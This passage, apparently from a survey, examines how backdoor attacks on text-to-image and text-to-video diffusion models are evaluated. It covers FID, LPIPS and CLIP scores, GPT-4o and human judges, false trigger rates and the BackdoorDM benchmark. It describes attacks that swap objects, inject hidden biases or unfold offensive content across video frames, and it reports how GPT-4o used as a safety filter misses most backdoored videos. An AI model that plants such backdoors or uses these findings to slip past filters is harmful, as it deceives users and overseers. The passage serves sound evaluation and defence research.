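| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 | 84.27 | 51.7 |
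| Hidden prompt | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 | 83.41 | 52.4 |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 | 70.87 | 48.5 |

All five metrics rank DreamBooth last, so any of them would reveal serious damage. Their rankings of the other four attacks differ. Of these four, EvilEdit has the best FID but the lowest GPT-4o accuracy, while BadT2I has the highest ViT accuracy but the worst LPIPS.

The table has no row for a clean model, but textual inversion can stand in for one. Its images are almost identical to the clean model's (LPIPS 0.0055), so the clean model's FID should be close to textual inversion's 18.44. That makes EvilEdit and BadT2I appear better than the model they attacked, but a backdoor is unlikely to have improved the generator. Differences of less than one point are more likely to reflect small shifts in the images that have little to do with quality.

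Chen and colleagues, who defined a trigger by its meaning instead of its wording, did include a clean model in their comparison:

| Model | FID | LPIPS | Clean CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 24.49 | 0.00 | 26.44 |
| VillanDiffusion | 24.48 | 0.67 | 26.45 |
| Semantic-level attack | 23.83 | 0.33 | 25.32 |
| IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger | 48.70 | 0.55 | 15.85 |

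VillanDiffusion has the highest LPIPS, but its FID and CLIP score are practically the same as the clean model's, so its images are different but seem to be just as good. IBA has a lower LPIPS than VillanDiffusion even though it clearly damaged the generator. LPIPS therefore measures how much the images change, whether or not they get worse. The semantic-level attack has a better FID than the clean model but a worse CLIP score, so reporting only one of these metrics could make the attack look like either an improvement or a loss.

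Evaluations also need to report clean performance alongside attack success, because an attacker can trade one for the other. For BadDiffusion on small photographs, Lin and colleagues found that FID rose from 18.21 with 10% poisoned training data to 18.46 with 30% and 26.54 with 90%. Going from 10% to 30% therefore lowered MSE substantially with almost no harm to the clean images, while going from 30% to 90% harmed them for a very small gain in accuracy on the target.

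### Why FID values from different papers don't match

Three attacks appear in both groups' results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lin and colleagues computed FID from 10,000 images, and Chen and colleagues used 5,000 captions:

| Attack | FID, 10,000 images | FID, 5,000 captions |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 24.21 |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 24.43 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 19.25 | 24.81 |

EvilEdit's and BadT2I's FIDs differ by less than 0.3 within either paper, but by more than 6 points if a reader takes one from each paper. The order of the attacks by FID is the same in both columns.

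Sample size probably explains much of the shift. The usual way of estimating FID gives values that are too high when the sample is small, and the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of images:

FID from N images ≈ true FID + K/N

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) showed that K differs between models. In one example, two separately trained networks with the same architecture swapped ranks as N changed. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), going from 50,000 images to 25,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average but left the ranking unchanged. That increase implies a K of about 33,000, so going from 10,000 images to 5,000 would add 3.3 points. The backdoor results differ by 5.6 to 6.5 points, so K may be larger for these models, or other settings may differ as well.

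The effect can be much larger with very small samples. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that, in tests on radiology images, the average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew twentyfold, even though the generator and the real data stayed the same. Yet at a fixed size below 500 images, FID varied less between repeated draws than the paper's proposed alternative. FID is better suited to comparing models within one experiment than to comparing published values. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats the bias as an open statistical problem and examines how many samples an accurate estimate requires.

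FID also depends on how the features are computed. Software libraries ship Inception-v3 with different weights, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) found FID surprisingly sensitive to the choice of weights. *TRIG* (2026) notes that resizing and compressing the images also change the score. One proposed replacement, CMMD, compares the two sets of images using features from CLIP and, unlike FID, doesn't assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. Another option is to change only the network. According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), earlier work found that features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, agree best with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones.

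Even a carefully computed FID may not track image quality. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a case where more computation per image made the pictures visibly sharper but worsened FID on COCO. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models' pictures of faces compared with human judgement. A backdoor paper can use FID most safely by comparing the clean and backdoored models with the same prompts, seeds, sample size and software. A large increase then suggests damage, but a small change in either direction is weak evidence about quality.

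### Damage close to the target

Every clean measure so far averages over ordinary prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked instead at prompts related to the target. They used the hidden-attribute attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, with black-and-white photos as the target style. When they prompted the backdoored model for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, it generated the cat in colour, so the backdoor had damaged the model's response to a clean prompt for the target style.

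To measure this, Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with the same subjects and neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". None contained the trigger. Their semantic drift score compares the encodings of a prompt x in the clean and the backdoored text encoder:

drift(x) = 1 − cosine similarity(clean encoding of x, backdoored encoding of x)

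A score of 0 means the two encodings point in the same direction. For the black-and-white target, the average drift of the related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry-style target and 1.50 for a dog target. These ratios show where the drift is concentrated, but a large ratio can also come from a very small drift in the controls.

Encoder drift matters to users only if it changes the images, so Chen and Zhu generated pairs of images from the clean and backdoored models with matched seeds and compared their CLIP similarity to the prompt. In the black-and-white test, similarity fell by as much as 0.10 for some related prompts, about a third of the original value, while the controls stayed near zero loss. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave t = −3.61 and p < 0.001. If each group contributed 120 values, the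 averages differ by a little under half a standard deviation. The effect is real, but most prompts must have lost far less similarity than the worst ones.

For the dog backdoor, the same test found no difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their argument that the backdoor still causes severe failures in the worst cases. The worst 5% of related prompts lost more than 0.0261 in similarity, compared with 0.0229 for the worst 5% of controls. At the 1% threshold, the controls lost slightly more.

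The black-and-white result shows how an average can hide local damage. If one COCO caption in a hundred asked for a black-and-white picture, and similarity fell by 0.10 for each of those captions, the average over all captions would fall by only 0.001. In BackdoorDM, the same type of attack with the same target has a clean accuracy of 86.18%, higher than any of the object-replacement attacks. Lin and colleagues used a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion, so the damage may not be identical, but it would hardly change the average score on general captions.

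Not every attack causes this drift. When Chen and Zhu tested textual inversion with a black-and-white target, the drift stayed close to zero for both related prompts and controls, which fits the attack's very low LPIPS in BackdoorDM. They also argue that a defence that only disables the trigger would leave the drift in place, since it doesn't repair the encoder's response to other prompts. If they are right, a success rate of zero after a defence doesn't prove that the model's original behaviour has been restored.

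### Prompts that almost contain the trigger

A backdoor may also activate when it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues measure this with a false trigger rate, the share of prompts with an incomplete trigger that still activate the backdoor. If the full trigger combines a subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, an ordinary user could easily write a prompt with three of the four.

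They trained the model with a penalty for reacting to fragments of the trigger. Without the penalty, the false trigger rate was 77.78% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL, a larger version. With the penalty at the strength they chose, the rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%. The attack success rate was 100% in all four cases, so it couldn't distinguish a precise backdoor from one that usually activated on fragments of the trigger.

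The low rates depend on the test prompts. Chen and colleagues describe building incomplete prompts from the same kind of fragments that the penalty used in training. They also modified prompts written by GPT-5, a language model, and these gave higher rates for some omissions:

| Missing from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| Action | 14.5 | 13.4 |
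| Object | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Two elements | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Three elements | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Unrelated prompts never activated the backdoor. An evaluator who tested only those would report an activation rate of zero, and one who averaged them with the near-triggers could make the rate as low as desired by adding more unrelated prompts.

A false trigger rate also matters more when people often write prompts that nearly match the trigger. Suppose that for every prompt with the full trigger, users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 write 50 that lack only the scene. At a false trigger rate of 17.8%, the backdoor would go off by accident about nine times for each time it went off as intended, giving users far more chances to notice it.

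## Human ratings and the checking of automatic judges

How likely a user is to notice a backdoor is a question about people, but studies with human raters have often asked them something else. Suppose one attack turns the dog in the umbrella into a cat, and another adds a McDonald's logo to a burger. If both work perfectly, people would probably answer four common questions like this:

| Question | Dog replaced by a cat | Burger with a logo |
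|---|---|---|
| Is the target in the picture? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the picture fit the prompt? | No, the animal is wrong | Yes |
| Does it look good? | Yes | Yes |
| Does anything seem wrong? | Yes, to anyone who asked for a dog | Probably not |

Only the last question measures whether a user would notice the attack.

An image can look good and still show the wrong concept. In *Awakening the Hydra*, annotators judged whether images generated from clean prompts showed the right concept, while an automatic aesthetics score measured their appeal. A model with 500 backdoors planted using BAGM showed the right concept in only 28.3% of its images for ImageNet concepts, compared with 97.8% for the clean model. The aesthetics score fell only from 5.04 to 4.52.

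An image can also fit the prompt and still contain the attacker's change. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, describe a backdoor that keeps everything the prompt asks for and changes only details the prompt doesn't specify. For example, the prompt "a doctor at work" doesn't mention age, so a model that always drew an old doctor would still follow it. They report that the attacker's chosen biases became four to eight times as common, and argue that a user who checks the image against the prompt would notice nothing wrong. Ratings of how well the image fits the prompt don't measure whether such a user would become suspicious for another reason.

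The user study in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) comes closer. Participants saw two images in random order, one normal and one with an implanted bias, both generated from the same seed. They first chose the one that looked anomalous or answered "Not Sure". The question about bias came second because asking it first would have told them what to look for.

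If raters can't see a difference, those who choose an image will pick the biased one about half the time. Ordinary users would find the bias harder to detect, because they have no clean image to compare it with and nobody has told them to look for an anomaly. A result near one half is therefore good evidence that the attack is hard to notice, unless raters based their choices on ordinary glitches such as malformed hands. Even if raters pick the biased image well over half the time, ordinary users might not notice anything wrong.

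Some biases are visible only across many pictures, as when a generator draws fifteen old doctors in a row. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that expose biases in ordinary generators, had people compare sets of images. In each of 40 questions, participants saw two prompts side by side, with 15 images from each, and chose the set that looked less biased in attributes the prompt didn't specify. The study collected 30 independent responses per question, and participants consistently saw more bias in the prompts the method had found than in random ones. A backdoor study could use the same design to compare sets from a clean and a backdoored model.

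### One annotator per image

*Awakening the Hydra* simulates eight attackers who modify the same model in turn. Each backdoor replaces one concept with another, such as sunglasses with a sandwich. The human evaluation used 100 random images per model, with one annotator per image, so it could not measure how often annotators would disagree. For a model with 500 backdoors, 100 images can cover at most a fifth of them.

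The same work reports rates from CLIP, so the two judges can be compared:

| Test | People (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra, 50 backdoors, LAION: attack success | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| BAGM, 250 backdoors, ImageNet: attack success | 59.4 | 79.2 |
| BAGM, 500 backdoors, COCO: clean accuracy | 77.2 | 34.2 |
| Hydra with optimised triggers but ordinary training: attack success | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| Hydra with random triggers but its own training method: attack success | 92.5 | 81.7 |

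For the full Hydra attack on three versions of Stable Diffusion, success rates were 2.6 to 5.2 points higher when judged by people than when judged by CLIP. *Awakening the Hydra* treats this small gap as a sign that the backdoor's effect is visible to people and not just to one automatic judge. That is reasonable for Hydra, but the other rows show that CLIP can't generally replace human raters. On COCO, annotators found the right concept in about three quarters of BAGM's clean images, while CLIP detected it in about a third.

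The last two rows come from a test of Hydra's components, and the judges rank the two variants in opposite orders. The 7.5-point difference between the human rates could be due to chance if each rate comes from 100 images, so the human ratings don't show which variant is better.

The CLIP judge is also hard to reconstruct. An image passes if its similarity to the text exceeds the 25th percentile of similarities from clean generations. About 75% of those clean images should therefore pass, but the clean model's accuracy under this judge was 94.4% to 95.9%. The threshold may have come from a different set of clean images.

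Some of the human results need checking too. EvilEdit has identical figures on all three datasets, including every human rating, CLIP rate and FID. Separate tests would not match to the decimal, so either one test was used for all three or someone copied the rows. BAGM's human success rate of 59.4% on ImageNet is also the same as its rate on LAION with 250 backdoors, so the 20-point gap in the table may be a copying error.

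### People and a multimodal model on the same attack

In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked two text-to-video models, LaVie and Open-Sora. Video is harder to judge because the target may not be visible in any single frame. One attack splits an offensive word across frames. Another gradually turns a background object, such as a billboard, into something insulting, and a third makes the whole scene increasingly unsettling.

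Wang and colleagues used a multimodal language model to check all the frames of each video for the target. Because such models can misinterpret images, they also asked volunteers to watch 100 randomly sampled videos and judge whether the target was there.

| Generator | Target | People (%) | Multimodal model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | Split word | 92.3 | 84.3 | +8.0 |
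| LaVie | Changing object | 91.6 | 86.5 | +5.1 |
| LaVie | Changing style | 90.2 | 88.2 | +2.0 |
| Open-Sora | Split word | 79.5 | 80.5 | −1.0 |
| Open-Sora | Changing object | 83.3 | 81.6 | +1.7 |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 93.5 | 96.4 | −2.9 |

People and the multimodal model detected the target in 0% of videos from the clean versions of both generators, so false alarms on ordinary videos were evidently rare.

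The success rates are close, which is encouraging for the multimodal judge. Only the 8-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, assuming the model judged the 1,000 videos generated for the attack test. The gap may arise because people join the two halves of a word more easily than the model does, but it doesn't recur on Open-Sora. People and the model also rank the three LaVie attacks in opposite orders, but people's rates for those attacks differ by only about 2 points, and a rate of 92% from 100 videos has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 96%.

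(A rate of 92.3% can't come from one yes/no verdict on each of 100 videos. The published figures may average the verdicts of several volunteers.)

Measuring agreement between people and the model requires both judgments of each video, because the two can find the target at similar rates and still disagree about individual videos. If people found the target in 90.2% of a set and the model found it in 88.2% of the same set, they could disagree on as few as 2% of the videos or as many as 21.6%.

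The volunteers also knew what to look for, so their answers measure attack success and not whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice. Such knowledge can also change a multimodal model's answers. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a safety filter, it flagged 12% of the backdoored videos. After they told it that harmful content might unfold over time, it flagged 52%. With the same hint but a single frame instead of 16, it flagged only 2%. Any check of a multimodal judge therefore applies only to the instructions and number of frames that the evaluator used.

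Wang and colleagues also used a multimodal model to measure whether the videos keep the content the user requested. They call preservation robust because it stayed above 70%, but on Open-Sora it fell from 89.6% for a model fine-tuned without a backdoor to between 71.0% and 74.9% with one. People may notice that loss even if they miss the target, and researchers could ask them about it in a human study.

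### Can human raters be trusted?

Vice and colleagues object that human evaluation can be subjective or biased, and prefer captioning and classification models because they provide "unique, unbiased perceptions of an output image". But the success rate of their shallow attack on Stable Diffusion was 88% according to one of their two automatic judges and 39% according to the other, so at least one must be biased if both are meant to measure the same thing.

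Their case for the attack also depends on what people notice. They argue that replacing a picture with unrelated content isn't practical, because people commonly check a generator's output and would see the change. A subtle logo is supposed to avoid this problem, but none of their proposed metrics uses human observers to test whether it does.

The objection is still a good reason to design human studies carefully. An evaluator can reduce bias by hiding which model or attack produced each image. Mixing in images from the clean model keeps raters from assuming that the target is always there, and shows how often they report it by mistake. Having several people judge each image reduces the effect of individual errors. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. However, they may all make the same mistake on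 an ambiguous image, such as one of an animal that is half dog and half cat.

With two or more raters, an evaluator can also measure how subjective the judgements are. The simplest measure is the share of images on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave as many yes and as many no verdicts as they actually did, but assigned them to images at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

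Suppose two raters judge 100 images from a strong attack:

| | Rater B: success | Rater B: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: success | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A: failure | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 images, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls 93% of the images successes, so the expected agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23, which is low. If they had instead agreed on 45 successes and 45 failures, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

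The low value means that the raters can't reliably identify the failures. Of the seven images that rater A rejected, rater B rejected only two. Both raters still put the success rate at 93%, so their disagreement hardly affects the estimate for a strong attack, but it matters a great deal if the evaluator wants to use the labels to test an automatic judge.

Adding clean images can instead make kappa misleadingly high. If the raters also judge 100 clean images and correctly reject them all, kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.90, although they still disagree about the same ten triggered images. A study should therefore report agreement on triggered images separately, preferably with the full table of verdicts.

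### From human labels to a judge's error rates

Once people have labelled a sample of images, an evaluator can run the automatic judge on the same images and count its errors. Suppose that raters label 400 images from one attack and find 240 successes and 160 failures:

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 216 | 24 |
| Judge: failure | 24 | 136 |

The judge's sensitivity is 216 / 240 = 0.90, and its false-positive rate is 24 / 160 = 0.15. The evaluator can use these two values to correct the success rate measured with the judge on a much larger set.

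In this example the judge and the raters disagree on 48 images, but both give a success rate of 60% because the judge's missed successes and false positives are equal in number. Comparing only the two totals would not reveal that the same judge would give a rate of 22.5% for an attack with a true success rate of 10%.

The human-labelled sample needs enough failed attacks as well as successful ones. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time, 200 random images contain only about ten failures. A judge that wrongly accepts one of those ten has an estimated false-positive rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 40%. Adding clean images would narrow the interval, but the estimate would no longer reflect how the judge handles failed attacks. A clean picture of a dog is easy to reject, while a failed attack whose target is a cat may produce an animal that is almost a cat. It is better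 to label more of the attack's own outputs, including extra images that the judge rejected, and then weight the results to match the original proportions.

Wang and colleagues gave a multimodal model 50 clean and 50 backdoored videos and asked whether the frames contained anything the prompt hadn't mentioned. This test yields both error rates, though the labels came from knowing which videos were backdoored, not from human raters. The model flagged 18% of the backdoored videos and 22% of the clean ones, so its answers were useless for telling them apart. The poor result may be due to the question as much as the model, because ordinary videos also contain background details that the prompt doesn't mention.

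Human labels could also settle the disagreements between GPT-4o and the ViT that Lin and colleagues found in BackdoorDM. Labels for a few hundred EvilEdit images would show how much of the 24-point gap comes from cats the ViT missed and how much from images GPT-4o wrongly accepted.

Checking preservation and clean accuracy takes more work, because GPT-4o generates the questions as well as the answers. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a furry cat in an orange suitcase. GPT-4o generates five questions: whether there is a cat, whether it is furry, whether there is a suitcase, whether it is orange, and whether the cat is inside it. An image with the cat beside the suitcase scores 80%. An image with an empty orange suitcase would score 40%, because three of the five questions depend on the cat. Human raters could confirm every answer and still think these scores misrepresent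 how much of the prompt appears in the image, so a study would have to check the questions too.

The first version of the BackdoorDM paper named GPT-4o as the basis of its evaluation method, while the abstract of the version Lin and colleagues published at NeurIPS refers more generally to a multimodal large language model. An evaluator who switches to another model would have to measure the new model's error rates. Some of the material for checking GPT-4o already exists, since a listing of the benchmark's files on AlphaNeural includes GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each attack. Having three people judge 200 images from each of the five object-replacement attacks would take 3,000 yes/no verdicts. For comparison, *MineTheGap* collected 1,200 responses, each from a participant comparing two sets of 15 images.

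## BackdoorDM as a common benchmark, and how far it has been taken up

BackdoorDM, the source of many of the numbers so far, is the most developed attempt at a common benchmark. Lin and colleagues published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They argue that the lack of a comprehensive benchmark makes fair comparisons difficult, and that research on backdoors in diffusion models is at an early stage compared with research on classifiers.

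The benchmark contains nine attack methods, four defences and three visualisation tools. Four of the attacks (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and InviBackdoor) were designed mainly for models that generate images from noise without a prompt. The other five target text-to-image models: BadT2I, BiBadDiff, EvilEdit, *Rickrolling the Artist* and the personalisation attacks based on textual inversion and DreamBooth. Some methods have several versions, such as BadT2I's patch, object and style attacks.

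Lin and colleagues group their measures under three headings, and the target type determines which of them apply:

| Heading | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Inputs with the trigger | MSE for fixed images and patches; success rate and preservation for patches, objects and styles; CLIP similarity to the target text for objects and styles |
| Utility | Inputs without the trigger | FID; for text-to-image models also LPIPS, CLIP score and accuracy |
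| Efficiency | The cost of planting the backdoor | Running time and data use |

BackdoorDM uses GPT-4o to judge patches, objects and styles alike, on the grounds that earlier judges needed a new classifier for every target or relied on ImageNet labels that didn't fit.

### From a prompt to a score

Take the prompt "Three black dogs running on the beach". To measure clean accuracy, GPT-4o first extracts the objects and their properties from the prompt. It then turns them into yes/no questions, along these lines:

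1. Are there dogs in the image?
2. Are there three of them?
3. Are they black?
4. Are they running?
5. Is there a beach?

GPT-4o answers each question from the image, and the score is the percentage of "yes" answers. A picture of two black dogs running on a beach would score 80%.

Suppose the prompt contains a trigger that replaces dogs with cats. The first question has to be dropped, because the answer would be no if the attack worked perfectly. Success instead depends on GPT-4o's answer to a separate question, whether the image contains any cat. Preservation covers what the backdoor isn't supposed to change, which clearly includes the beach.

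It is harder to decide what to do with "three", "black" and "running". These words described the dogs, so an evaluator could drop them along with the dogs. But a neat replacement would show three black cats running, so an evaluator could also apply them to the cats. The choice can change the preservation score completely:

| Image | Success | Preservation, beach only | Preservation, all four properties |
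|---|---|---|---|
| Three black cats running on a beach | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ginger cat asleep on a beach | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| Three black cats running in a forest | Yes | 0% | 75% |
| Three black dogs running on a beach | No | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o generates the questions, so they depend partly on how it interprets its instructions. To get the same preservation score, two evaluators need the same questions as well as the same images.

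### Weak points in the procedure

The questions overlap, as in the earlier example of the cat in the orange suitcase. Four of the five questions here depend on the dogs, so an image of an empty beach would score 20%, and an image of three black dogs running through a forest would score 80%.

The success rate has the opposite problem, because it rests on a single question. One question is enough for "any cat", but not for a target with several parts. For example, one target in SemBD, the semantic-level attack by Chen and colleagues, is "An astronaut riding a horse wearing a backpack on Mars". If the image shows an astronaut standing on Mars without a horse, the answer depends on whether the question covers only the astronaut or the whole scene. A list of questions, like the one used for preservation, would show which parts of the target appeared.

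GPT-4o also computes the percentage itself. Language models can make arithmetic errors, which would look like differences between attacks. It would be safer to have the model return only the answers and compute the percentage with ordinary software. If the published evaluation logs contain the individual answers, anyone could recount them.

The model is also proprietary. If OpenAI no longer offers the version that Lin and colleagues used, an evaluator could rescore the old images with a new judge, which would make old and new results comparable without retraining the backdoored models.

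Efficiency scores are also difficult to compare, because Lin and colleagues state data use in different units for different attacks. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means altering 5,000 of them. A personalisation attack needs only a handful of photographs, but they may make up most or all of its training set. Which attack appears more efficient could therefore depend on whether data use is given as a percentage or as a number of images.

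Papers from 2026 have added another measure, the number of parameters trained. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that its object attack trains 6.32 million parameters, which is 0.11% of the parameters in the generator's three text encoders combined, but 0.91% of those in the one encoder it changes.

### What the benchmark makes comparable

BackdoorDM clearly improves comparisons between attacks with the same type of target. It evaluates the five object-replacement attacks with the same target, judge and measures, so a reader can see that EvilEdit keeps far more of the scene than the hidden-prompt attack. Before the benchmark, a reader would have had to combine results from several papers to make that comparison.

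Lin and colleagues say that most scores are not comparable across target types. This is obvious when comparing MSE with a success rate, but it also applies to measures with the same name. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, BadT2I's success rate as judged by GPT-4o is 99.6% for its patch target, 91.3% for its style target and 40.3% for its object target. Recognising a patch from a sample picture is a different task from deciding whether a style is present, and GPT-4o's error rates probably differ between them.

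A standard benchmark also needs someone to check and correct its results, because later papers may copy them. In AlphaNeural's listing of the benchmark's files, EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a clean accuracy and a preservation score of exactly 76.60%. The match is suspicious because the two scores come from different prompts and questions. It may be a coincidence, but the same listing also contains the duplicated figures for textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack.

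BackdoorDM leaves out image editing, image restoration and video, so it has no measure for a backdoor such as BadAction, which freezes a video after a sequence of camera movements. Its five target types also do not include a changed action, which *Tuning Just Enough* tests.

The benchmark's text-to-image results are also limited to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, which each have one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three. *Tuning Just Enough* found that attacking one of them was enough to replace an object, but that overriding the whole prompt required attacking all three. Attacking only the two CLIP encoders had a 70% success rate at overriding the whole prompt, compared with 98% for all three. An attack's rank on the older models therefore may not carry over to newer ones.

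### What papers measured in 2026

Chen and colleagues, *When LoRA Betrays* and *Tuning Just Enough* all present new attacks on text-to-image models. None of them follows BackdoorDM's protocol, or cites BackdoorDM or any other benchmark for backdoors in image generators. *Awakening the Hydra* also uses its own combination of judges.

| Work | What decides success | Measures on clean prompts | Test size |
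|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge not named | FID, CLIP score, LPIPS | 100 prompts with the trigger; 5,000 captions for FID |
| *When LoRA Betrays* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | FID, CLIP score, LPIPS | 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images per target, from one prompt each |
| *Tuning Just Enough* | Fine-tuned CLIP classifiers, or BLIP answering a question | FID, CLIP score | 50 captions for whole-prompt and style attacks; 10,000 captions for FID |
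| *Awakening the Hydra* | CLIP threshold, or one human annotator | Accuracy by the same judges, FID, aesthetics score | 100 images per model for the human ratings |

The missing information about the judge matters most for Chen and colleagues' results. They publish their metrics, 100 test prompts written by GPT-5 and results for several random seeds, but a success rate of 100% is hard to interpret when a reader doesn't know what counted as a success. For their astronaut on Mars, a strict judge and a lenient one could score many images differently.

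*When LoRA Betrays* uses the most test images, but in its main experiment every triggered image comes from the prompt "a photo of a cool car". With 5,000 images, a success rate of 99.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 99.6% to 99.9%, but that interval applies only to this prompt. The result doesn't show whether "a cool car parked outside a bakery" would activate the backdoor.

*Tuning Just Enough* has the reverse problem, with varied prompts but few of them. Even if an attack succeeds on all 50 captions, the confidence interval extends down to 93%. The paper compares full retraining of the encoders with a more lightweight method for overriding the whole prompt. Across five targets, average success was 97.8% with full retraining and 99% with the lightweight method. The paper calls this an increase, but with so few captions, a 1.2-point gap could easily be chance. The evidence supports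 its main claim that the lightweight method works about as well.

*Awakening the Hydra* needed a rule for averaging many backdoors in one model. It first averages the success rates of each attacker's backdoors and then averages over the attackers:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ ASR of attacker a

Here N is the number of attackers, and each attacker counts equally, however many backdoors they planted. If one attacker plants 99 backdoors that always work and another plants one that never does, averaging over attackers gives 50%, while averaging over all 100 backdoors gives 99%.

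New measures are still appearing as well. *When LoRA Betrays* introduces a semantic manipulation index, which divides an image's CLIP similarity to the target concept by its similarity to the original one:

SMI = similarity(image, target text) / similarity(image, original text)

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A value above 1 means the image matches the target better. In the paper's main comparison, the attacks rank in the same order by this index as by success rate, but the differences are smaller. BadT2I scores 1.32 with a success rate of 75.2%, and the new attack scores 1.43 with 99.8%.

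The agreement does not hold in a second experiment, where the trigger makes an artistic style produce unsafe content. For the cyberpunk style, the success rate was higher for nudity (87.5%) than for horror (75.1%), but the index was slightly higher for horror (1.37 compared with 1.34). If Gemini judged both categories equally well, a reader who had only the index would wrongly pick the horror attack as the more reliable one.

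### The same attacks under three protocols

Chen and colleagues and *When LoRA Betrays* both tested older attacks for comparison, and several of these are also in BackdoorDM. All three sets of results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | BackdoorDM (%) | Chen and colleagues (%) | *When LoRA Betrays* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 96.8 | 97.56 | Not tested |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 100 | 98.3 |
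| Personalisation | 51.3 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 53.6 | 75.2 |

(The BackdoorDM figures are for the hidden-prompt, DreamBooth and object versions. The other two works don't say which personalisation attack they used, but DreamBooth fits best. *When LoRA Betrays* lists 860 million modified parameters, far more than textual inversion would change, and Chen and colleagues' LPIPS of 0.47 is much closer to BackdoorDM's value for DreamBooth than to its value for textual inversion.)

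The last three attacks rank in the same order in every column, which is encouraging, but the rates differ. EvilEdit fails on about four images in ten in BackdoorDM and almost never in the other two, and it overtakes *Rickrolling the Artist* in Chen and colleagues' results.

The judge is one possible reason for the mismatch. Another is that the test prompts differed, since short prompts such as "a photo of a cool car" leave little besides the trigger to influence the image. The targets, triggers and training settings may have differed too. *When LoRA Betrays* used the official code for its baselines, so sharing code was evidently not enough to make the results match.

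This makes it impossible to rank the two new attacks against each other. SemBD's 100% and the LoRA attack's 99.8% come from different prompts and probably different judges, and each is within two points of the score its own paper reports for EvilEdit. If both groups had also run BackdoorDM's object-replacement test, its harder prompts might have revealed a gap. SemBD would have needed an adapted version, since its trigger is the meaning of the whole prompt, which an evaluator can't simply insert into an existing caption.

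The two sets of results agree better on the clean measures. For *Rickrolling the Artist*, EvilEdit and BadT2I, LPIPS runs from 0.17 to 0.21 in BackdoorDM and from 0.18 to 0.23 in Chen and colleagues' results, and the three attacks rank in the same order in both. The clean CLIP scores for each attack differ by at most 0.5. Because the two groups worked separately, this agreement suggests that LPIPS and the clean CLIP score could be standardised with little effort. Only FID differs clearly, as expected, because it depends on sample size.

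The choice of clean prompts can change the conclusion about whether an attack harms a model's normal output. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that EvilEdit lowered Stable Diffusion's CLIP score from 33.12 to 28.31, but Chen and colleagues found no loss, with 26.44 for the clean model and 26.82 after EvilEdit. The LoRA paper's clean prompt was "a photo of a car", one word away from its trigger "cool car", so its score may reflect damage close to the trigger that a test on more varied prompts would miss.

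The paper also uses two different reference sets to compute FID. It compares images from the older attacks with those of the original Stable Diffusion, but compares images from its own attack with those of a harmless LoRA, one of the small add-on files that it studies. The paper explains this choice, which makes sense because a user who downloads an add-on expects the model to change. But it means that the new attack's lower FID (15.97, compared with 16.31 for EvilEdit) is not evidence that it does less damage.

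### What counts as a detected backdoor

Papers on defences face the same lack of agreement, because they have to decide which inputs a detector should flag. For each attack, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 prompts with a trigger, sampled from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. It classes a prompt as backdoored if it contains the trigger, and measures detection accuracy and how often the defence identifies every word or symbol of the trigger.

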